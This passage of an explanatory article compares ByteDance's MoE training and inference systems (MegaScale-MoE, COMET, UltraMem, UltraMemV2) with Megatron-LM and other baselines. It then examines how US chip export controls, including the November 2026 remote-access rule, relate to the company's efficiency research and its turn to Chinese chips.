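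On 1,440 H800s, MegaScale-MoE processed 1.41 million tokens per second, 1.88 times as many as Megatron-LM. Across clusters of 240 to 1,440 GPUs, it was 1.65 to 1.88 times as fast with a fixed batch size, and 1.74 to 1.79 times as fast when the batch grew with the cluster. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) was 32.5% on the smallest cluster and 27.9% on the largest.

As with the original MegaScale, Jin and colleagues compared their system with a version of Megatron-LM that was months old. They ran Megatron-LM with tensor parallelism inside each server, although it also supports expert parallelism. They say they chose the best configuration for each system. In a separate test on one server, with the other optimizations turned off, the new way of splitting the model raised MFU by between 14.9% and 32.9%. So a substantial part of the 1.88-fold improvement comes from how the model is split, which doesn't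 depend on ByteDance's kernels.

### An outside test of COMET

ByteDance released COMET's code, and researchers at three Swedish universities tested it on four A100s in September 2026 (Liu, Cui and Pericas, 2026, *Analytical Resource Management for Fine-grained MoE Computation-Communication Overlap*). They measured only prefill, the stage in which a model processes a prompt before it starts to answer. They found that the public A100 version uses three thread blocks for communication in the second half of the layer, whatever the workload. Their own version calculates a suitable number before each launch and made whole-model prefill 1.185 times as fast on average.

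COMET was also slower than Megatron in these tests. In the arrangement the researchers report in most detail, their version was 1.21 to 1.34 times as fast as COMET, depending on the model, but only 1.00 to 1.06 times as fast as Megatron. Megatron was therefore 20% to 26% faster than the public COMET code. The gap depended on input length. For Granite, the smallest of the three models, it was 58% at 1,024 tokens and 3% at 16,384.

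This is consistent with the H800 results, where COMET used kernels that engineers had timed in advance and that assigned far more thread blocks to communication. But anyone who runs the public code on A100s shouldn't expect the published speedups. The test also supports the basic design, because the same kernels beat Megatron on all inputs of 4,096 tokens or more once Liu, Cui and Pericas had corrected the division of thread blocks.

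Overlap doesn't solve the problem of overloaded experts either. When Zhang and colleagues made the load more uneven, COMET was still faster than the other systems, but all of them, including COMET, slowed down. LAER-MoE, which Peking University developed with ByteDance researchers, rearranges the experts across GPUs at every training step and was up to 1.69 times as fast as Megatron on 32 A100s. Liu, Wang and colleagues didn't test it against COMET, but they consider the two approaches compatible.

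### UltraMem: a table instead of experts

When the model generates text, the bottleneck is instead reading parameters from memory. The model produces one token at a time for each user, and the GPU takes longer to read the parameters for each token than to do the arithmetic. A single token needs only a few experts, but the tokens of 64 users together may need nearly all of them. Huang, Min and colleagues (2024) found in *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* that an MoE model generated text 2 to 6 times more slowly than a dense model with the same amount of computation.

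UltraMem keeps the dense feed-forward layers and stores its additional parameters in large tables of short vectors, called values. The largest model has six tables, each with 1,792 rows and 1,792 columns. Each table holds about 3.2 million values, of which the model uses 84 for each token.

To find the right values, UltraMem builds on an earlier design, product-key memory, which has one key for each row of values and one for each column. The model compares the token with these 3,584 keys, because comparing it with a separate key for each of the 3.2 million values would take far too much computation. A value's score is the sum of its row's score and its column's score, so the model can find the 42 best values by looking only where the 42 best rows and 42 best columns cross, which leaves 1,764 candidates.

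Adding the scores has a drawback. The second-best value is always in the same row or the same column as the best one, so the selection isn't very varied. UltraMem replaces the sum with a method based on Tucker decomposition, a way of building a large table of numbers from small ones. Each row *i* gets two scores, *r*₁ᵢ and *r*₂ᵢ, and each column *j* gets *c*₁ⱼ and *c*₂ⱼ. A learned 2 × 2 matrix *C* combines them:

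$$s_{ij}=\sum_{a=1}^{2}\sum_{b=1}^{2} r_{ai}\,C_{ab}\,c_{bj}$$

The best row can now be different for each column, so the model can no longer pick the best rows and columns separately. UltraMem therefore approximates *C* as the product of two vectors, which gives every row and column a single provisional score. It uses these scores to make a shortlist, then calculates exact scores for the shortlist only.

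UltraMem also makes each stored vector do the work of four. Four learned matrices *W*₁ to *W*₄ turn the physical table *V* into four virtual tables, *VW*₁ to *VW*₄. Computing these tables in full would be expensive. Instead, the model first adds up the vectors it has selected for each virtual table, weighted by their scores *ŝ*ₚ, and only then multiplies the four sums by the matrices:

$$o=\sum_{p=1}^{4} W_p^{\top}\left(V^{\top}\hat{s}_p\right)$$

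These two ideas account for only part of the improvement over product-key memory. In tests based on a 151-million-parameter model, all the changes together reduced the validation loss by 0.092. Virtual expansion contributed 0.017 of that and Tucker scoring 0.008. Two simpler changes contributed 0.022 each: using twice as many vectors of half the length, and gradually lowering the tables' learning rate.

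### Less reading, but not less training

Huang and colleagues estimate how many parameters one sparse layer has to read for a batch of *B* tokens:

$$\text{MoE: }\min(2B,\,N_{\text{experts}})\times 2D^2 \qquad\qquad \text{UltraMem: }\min(Bm,\,N_{\text{values}})\times \tfrac{D}{2}$$

*D* is the width of the model, *m* is the number of values per token, and the MoE model uses two experts per token. The appendix gives *D* = 2,048, 34 experts and *m* = 84 for the largest models. With a batch of 64, the MoE layer reads all 34 experts, or 34 × 8.4 million = 285 million parameters. The UltraMem layer reads 64 × 84 × 1,024 = 5.5 million, about 52 times fewer. The formula understates the difference because, according to the model dimensions in the appendix, each expert has 19.1 million parameters rather than 8.4 million, which would make the ratio about 118.

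The whole model's speedup is much smaller because the formula leaves out attention and UltraMem's dense layers. On an A100, UltraMem was at most 6 times as fast as the MoE model, at a batch size of 64. It ran almost as fast as a dense model with the same computation.

UltraMem mainly makes the model more efficient to run, not to train. It needs practically the same computation per token as the MoE model, 3.50 billion operations compared with 3.52 billion. Its advantage in memory reads shrinks as the batch grows and disappears at batch sizes in the tens of thousands. Each training step covered about 4.2 million tokens, spread across many GPUs. The tables are also too large for one GPU, so looking up values during training requires extra communication between GPUs.

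At equal size and computation, UltraMem did worse than MoE at the smallest scale and better at larger ones. With 151 million activated parameters, its validation loss was 2.67, against 2.63 for MoE. At 680 million it was slightly better than MoE, and at 1.6 billion its loss was 2.24, against 2.30. At the largest size, it averaged 40.9 over ten benchmarks, compared with 37.1 for MoE. That average includes MMLU, which was uninformative because both models scored about 25%, no better than guessing on its four-choice questions.

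### What the second version fixed

The MoE model in these comparisons used two experts per token. By 2025, leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 used eight smaller ones, which works considerably better. Huang, Bao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *UltraMemV2* that the first UltraMem matched only two-expert models and fell well short of eight-expert ones.

UltraMemV2, from August 2025, puts a memory layer in every transformer block and turns each value into a tiny expert. In the first version, a value's contribution depended only on its lookup score. Now each value also has a second vector, and the contribution depends on how that vector compares with the token as well. UltraMemV2 also replaces the four matrices of the virtual tables with a single shared matrix, because the saved parameters were more useful in the feed-forward layers.

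With these changes, UltraMemV2 roughly matched eight-expert models. It averaged 61.8 on nine benchmarks, compared with 62.1 for OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after the same amount of training. Huang, Bao and colleagues also compared UltraMemV2 with an internal ByteDance MoE model that activates 2.5 billion of its 60 billion parameters. After 1.6 trillion tokens, UltraMemV2 trailed 60.3 to 61.6 on a set of public benchmarks and was weakest in mathematics and code. After another 250 billion tokens of high-quality text, it led 69.1 to 68.1. UltraMemV2 therefore seems to depend more than the MoE model on the last stage of training.

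Results on long texts were mixed. UltraMemV2 scored 7.9 points higher than an MoE model on learning from examples in the prompt and 6.2 points higher on remembering conversations with many turns. But the MoE model had only half as many total parameters, so the design may not account for all of the improvement. On questions that require combining several pieces of information, UltraMemV2 scored 17.7 and the smaller MoE model scored 34.8.

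It is also unclear how much of the speed advantage remains. A 60-billion-parameter version that used 768 values per layer did better than a 120-billion-parameter version that used 256, but using more values means reading more memory. The first UltraMem used only 84 in each of six layers. Huang, Bao and colleagues claim much lower memory access than MoE but don't report inference speed, so the sixfold speedup has been shown only for the first UltraMem.

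Neither UltraMem paper names a released ByteDance model that uses the design. Jin and colleagues describe a large production run that used more than 10,000 GPUs for months to train a mixture-of-experts model with 200 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active for each token.

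## What does this work show about US chip export controls?

ByteDance developed these systems on chips from Nvidia, an American company. Since 2022 the US government has limited which of those chips Chinese companies can buy, because it fears that advanced AI will strengthen China's military. A company that gets a third more training out of each chip can do more with the chips it is still allowed to buy. Whether the limits drove ByteDance to this research depends partly on which chips the company had and when it could buy them.

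### The chips and the rules

The restrictions began on August 26, 2022, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* quotes the company's statement. A general rule followed in October, with chip controls taking effect on the 21st, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The controls covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for China with slower links between chips.

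The government closed that gap a year later. Nvidia (2023) told investors in an October 17, 2023 filing that the new limits depended on a chip's total processing performance and performance density. The company now needed licenses for the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and even the RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, set November 17 as the effective date and said it would apply a presumption of denial to license applications for China.

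The government applied the limits to five of Nvidia's data-center chips from October 23, without giving the company the month's notice. TechNode (2023) named ByteDance among the customers that could no longer obtain Nvidia's AI products. Fortune (2023) cited a report that Nvidia had already completed its 2023 orders and had been trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders early.

| Work | Nvidia chips named | License needed for China since |
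|---|---|---|
| MegaScale, February 2024 | More than 10,000 "Ampere" GPUs | August 2022 if A100, October 2023 if A800 |
| UltraMem, November 2024 | A100, in the speed test | August 2022 |
| COMET, February 2025 | H800 and L20 | October 2023 for the H800; Nvidia's filing doesn't list the L20 |
| MegaScale-MoE, May 2025 | 1,440 H800s | October 2023 |
| ByteRobust, October 2025 | 9,600 "Hopper" GPUs | August 2022 if H100, October 2023 if H800 |

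Jiang and colleagues wrote that ByteDance's largest training cluster had more than 10,000 Ampere GPUs as of September 2023, and that the company was building large clusters with the newer Hopper chips. They don't name the Ampere model. The published speeds fit a chip with a peak of 312 teraFLOP/s, which matches both the A100 and the A800, since the two differ only in their GPU-to-GPU links. ByteDance could have bought A100s before late August 2022 or A800s until October 2023.

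The MegaScale paper doesn't give the clusters' locations, either. Location matters because the early rules depended on the chip's destination rather than the buyer's nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the license requirement for Chinese companies' units abroad to November 17, 2023. Before then, a ByteDance subsidiary outside China could generally have bought A100s or H100s without a license. So the paper isn't evidence that ByteDance broke or evaded the rules.

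Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, discussed the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 363* (Clark, 2024). He described ByteDance as "notionally subject" to controls on the A100, H100, A800 and H800, and took the paper as a sign that the company could still get such chips. All four needed licenses when Clark wrote in March 2024, but the paper describes September 2023, when Nvidia could still sell the A800 and H800 to China freely. This doesn't affect Clark's broader conclusion that some Chinese companies were training at a scale within an order of magnitude of the leading American ones, despite the controls.

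Jiang and colleagues never mention export controls. They say the project was needed because of the scale of training, in which a single job now takes up a whole cluster that many jobs used to share. They also link the new Hopper clusters to Nvidia "ramping up production", so they seem to have thought at the time that supply depended on Nvidia's output. The cluster's network used switch chips from Broadcom, another American company.

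### What 16,460 GPUs would mean

One way to express MegaScale's gain is as a number of chips. MegaScale reached 55.2% utilization on 12,288 GPUs, where Megatron-LM reached 41.2%. To do the same amount of useful work at Megatron-LM's utilization, ByteDance would need

$$12{,}288\times\frac{55.2}{41.2}\approx 16{,}460\ \text{GPUs}$$

or about 4,170 more than it used.

This is probably too low for that version of Megatron-LM, because its utilization was still falling as the cluster grew, from 43.3% on 8,192 GPUs to 41.2% on 12,288. If its throughput kept growing at the same rate as between those two sizes, it would need about 17,300 GPUs to match MegaScale's tokens per second. But a company that ran MegaScale's altered model on an up-to-date Megatron-LM might need far fewer than 4,000 extra chips.

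The number also doesn't show that ByteDance was short of GPUs. A company with unlimited access to chips would save just as many, and would have the same reason to avoid paying for them. A company with only 12,288 GPUs and ordinary software could still train the model, but it would take about a third longer. Having too few chips mostly delays a fixed training job, unless the delay is so long that competitors have moved on to newer models.

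### Does efficiency weaken the controls?

There is a good argument that this work weakens the controls. Once ByteDance has written a faster training system, it can use it on every suitable chip it owns, including those it bought before the rules changed, and export licensing can't prevent that. The argument is stronger for the H800, which computes as fast as the H100 but has slower links between chips because of the first rule. COMET sends data over those links while computation continues, and MegaScale-MoE also reduces the amount of data sent. Both papers measured large speedups on H800s, so ByteDance's software recovered some of the performance lost to the rule. Finding out how much would require the same tests on H100s.

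Still, software can only make better use of the chips a company has. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so even perfect software would make MegaScale's cluster only 1.8 times as fast. A new generation of chips can bring a larger gain. Meta's 16,384 H100s, at 41% utilization, did about 6.6 million trillion useful operations per second, three times as many as ByteDance's 12,288 Ampere GPUs in the MegaScale test. Matching Meta with the older chips would take about 38,600 of them at MegaScale's utilization. ByteDance did get Hopper chips before the rules tightened, but it would likewise need more of its older chips to match each later generation it cannot buy.

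The amount of training has grown as well. ByteDance's Seed team estimates that leading foreign labs may train their models on nearly 200 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips*. At the speed of the 2024 test, MegaScale would need 3.2 years to process that many tokens with its 175-billion-parameter model, and Megatron-LM would need 4.3. Nobody would train that way today, since sparse models need much less arithmetic per token, but in this comparison the software saves about a quarter of the time. Any further reduction has to come from more chips, better chips or a different model.

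ByteDance also published its methods, and American labs can use them. It released COMET's code, and it built MegaScale on a framework that Nvidia had released for free. If labs in both countries become 1.34 times as efficient, the ratio between their computing power stays the same. How much shared gains weaken the controls depends on what the controls are for. They do little harm if the US wants to stay ahead, but if it wants to keep China from building a weapon or surveillance system that needs a fixed amount of computing, they help China however fast American labs advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists both maintaining US technological leadership and limiting the development of advanced weapons as purposes of its 2023 rule.

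The controls may also have had little to do with the research. Any company that pays for 12,288 GPUs has a reason to avoid paying for 4,000 more, and with that many GPUs, machines will fail almost every day. American companies have done similar work without their government restricting their supply of chips. Nvidia reached a similar utilization on a smaller A100 cluster in 2022, and Meta developed partial restarts for even larger clusters.

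This seems the best explanation for MegaScale itself. ByteDance could buy suitable chips until shortly before the paper appeared, and its engineers faced the same problems as those running any very large cluster. It is less complete for COMET and MegaScale-MoE, because the export rules led to slow links that made their central problem worse. Even so, mixture-of-experts models exchange a lot of data on any hardware, and American developers have the same reason to hide the resulting delay.

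As a test of the controls, then, MegaScale came too early. The better evidence is what happened to ByteDance's chip supply afterwards.

### The rules reach rented chips

US policy both tightened and loosened after 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls in January 2025 and added a control on the weights (trained parameters) of certain advanced models. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework would have created a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

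In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed US policy on sales to China by replacing the presumption of denial for certain chips with a case-by-case review. Its conditions limited shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to US customers, and required buyers to screen out unauthorized remote users.

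Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. On November 15, 2026, the US government announced a rule against this, which took effect four days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster explains that exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.

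The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An A100 scores 312 × 16, or about 5,000, and an H100 or H800 scores about 15,800. About 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s reach the threshold. A cluster of 12,288 A100s would have about five times the threshold amount, and the 1,440 H800s in MegaScale-MoE's main test would have almost twice that amount. The rule adds linked data centers together, so splitting a cluster between sites that work as one wouldn't keep it under the threshold.

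Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October that remote access through overseas data centers could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), an Associated Press report. The forecast predates the rule, and some of that access may continue under license. But if Chinese companies lost all of it, they would need to become 1.5 times as efficient to compensate. That is more than the 1.34 times MegaScale gained over Megatron-LM, and ByteDance has already used that gain.

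Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule of Tencent's next models. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, said Chinese AI companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's most advanced chips. Buying them directly has also become harder. According to the same report, Nvidia is no longer shipping the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to China, although the US government had approved some sales there.

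### ByteDance turns to other chips

ByteDance had begun looking for other chip suppliers before November. In June, Howard Liu (2026) of the *South China Morning Post* reported that the company had bought tens of thousands of AI processors from Iluvatar, a Shanghai chipmaker, and was talking to other Chinese suppliers. US rules were only part of the reason, since Beijing was also pressing companies to use Chinese chips.

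The shift has since gone further, with ByteDance moving part of its 2027 chip budget to domestic suppliers, according to a Reuters report relayed in The News International's *China's tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026). The company plans to spend more on chips of its own design and to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon. Analysts warned that this could slow AI development, because Chinese chips may not catch up with Nvidia's. ByteDance also needs a manufacturer for its own chips, and companies that use Samsung or Taiwan's TSMC could face tougher US restrictions.

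Another option is to use weaker Nvidia chips. Qianer Liu reports in *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training*, citing three people with direct knowledge, that ByteDance and other Chinese companies have trained models by connecting large numbers of chips made for desktop computers. These chips usually lack the fast direct links of data-center GPUs, so moving data between them is likely to be the main difficulty. ByteDance's research on hiding communication should help, but only up to a point, since COMET gained less on the L20 cards, which had slow links, than on the H800s.

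ByteDance has also trained models without Nvidia chips. Yicai Global reported in December 2026 that the company had finished pre-training its Seed-OSS models, the long first stage of training, on Chinese-made chips. The report does not give the chips' names, number or utilization, so it shows that such training is possible but not how efficient it was. ByteDance says the experience will prepare it for larger runs on the next generation of Chinese processors, and that it wants to use computing power more efficiently by improving its training systems and model designs. This plan clearly connects efficiency research to the supply of chips, a connection that is not clear in the MegaScale paper.

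Overlapping communication with computation, isolating suspect machines quickly and storing parameters in UltraMem's tables are ideas that don't depend on one manufacturer's chips, so they should carry over more easily than COMET's kernels. Engineers wrote and timed those kernels for particular Nvidia GPUs and would have to write new ones for Huawei's or Cambricon's chips. DeepSeek has started on such work. In November it released a routine for Huawei's Ascend 950 that reaches up to 98.5% of the chip's theoretical peak, though the figure covers one operation in processing a prompt and is not comparable to the MFU of a training run.

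None of this has kept ByteDance from attempting very large models. In August 2026, OODA Loop's *ByteDance targets mega AI model nearing Anthropic's Mythos* relayed a report that the company was in the early stages of training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, three times the size of the largest Chinese model released by then. The summary doesn't specify the chips ByteDance was using or their location. If ByteDance was renting them abroad, the November rule could affect this training run or later ones.

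Computing power is especially important to the Seed team because it plans to scale up pre-training, which takes more chips. Many developers improve their models through distillation, which means training on the output of a stronger model. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American AI companies are cracking down on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on, while the US government restricts those developers' access to chips. Zhu Wenjia, a senior executive at Seed, told Yicai that the team had decided against distillation because it makes the quality of a team's own pre-training hard to judge.

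Seed's managers admit that they still lag significantly behind OpenAI and Anthropic. They attribute this to the American labs' head start in research expertise, engineering and investment. A shortage of chips may have contributed, but the managers don't name export controls as the cause.
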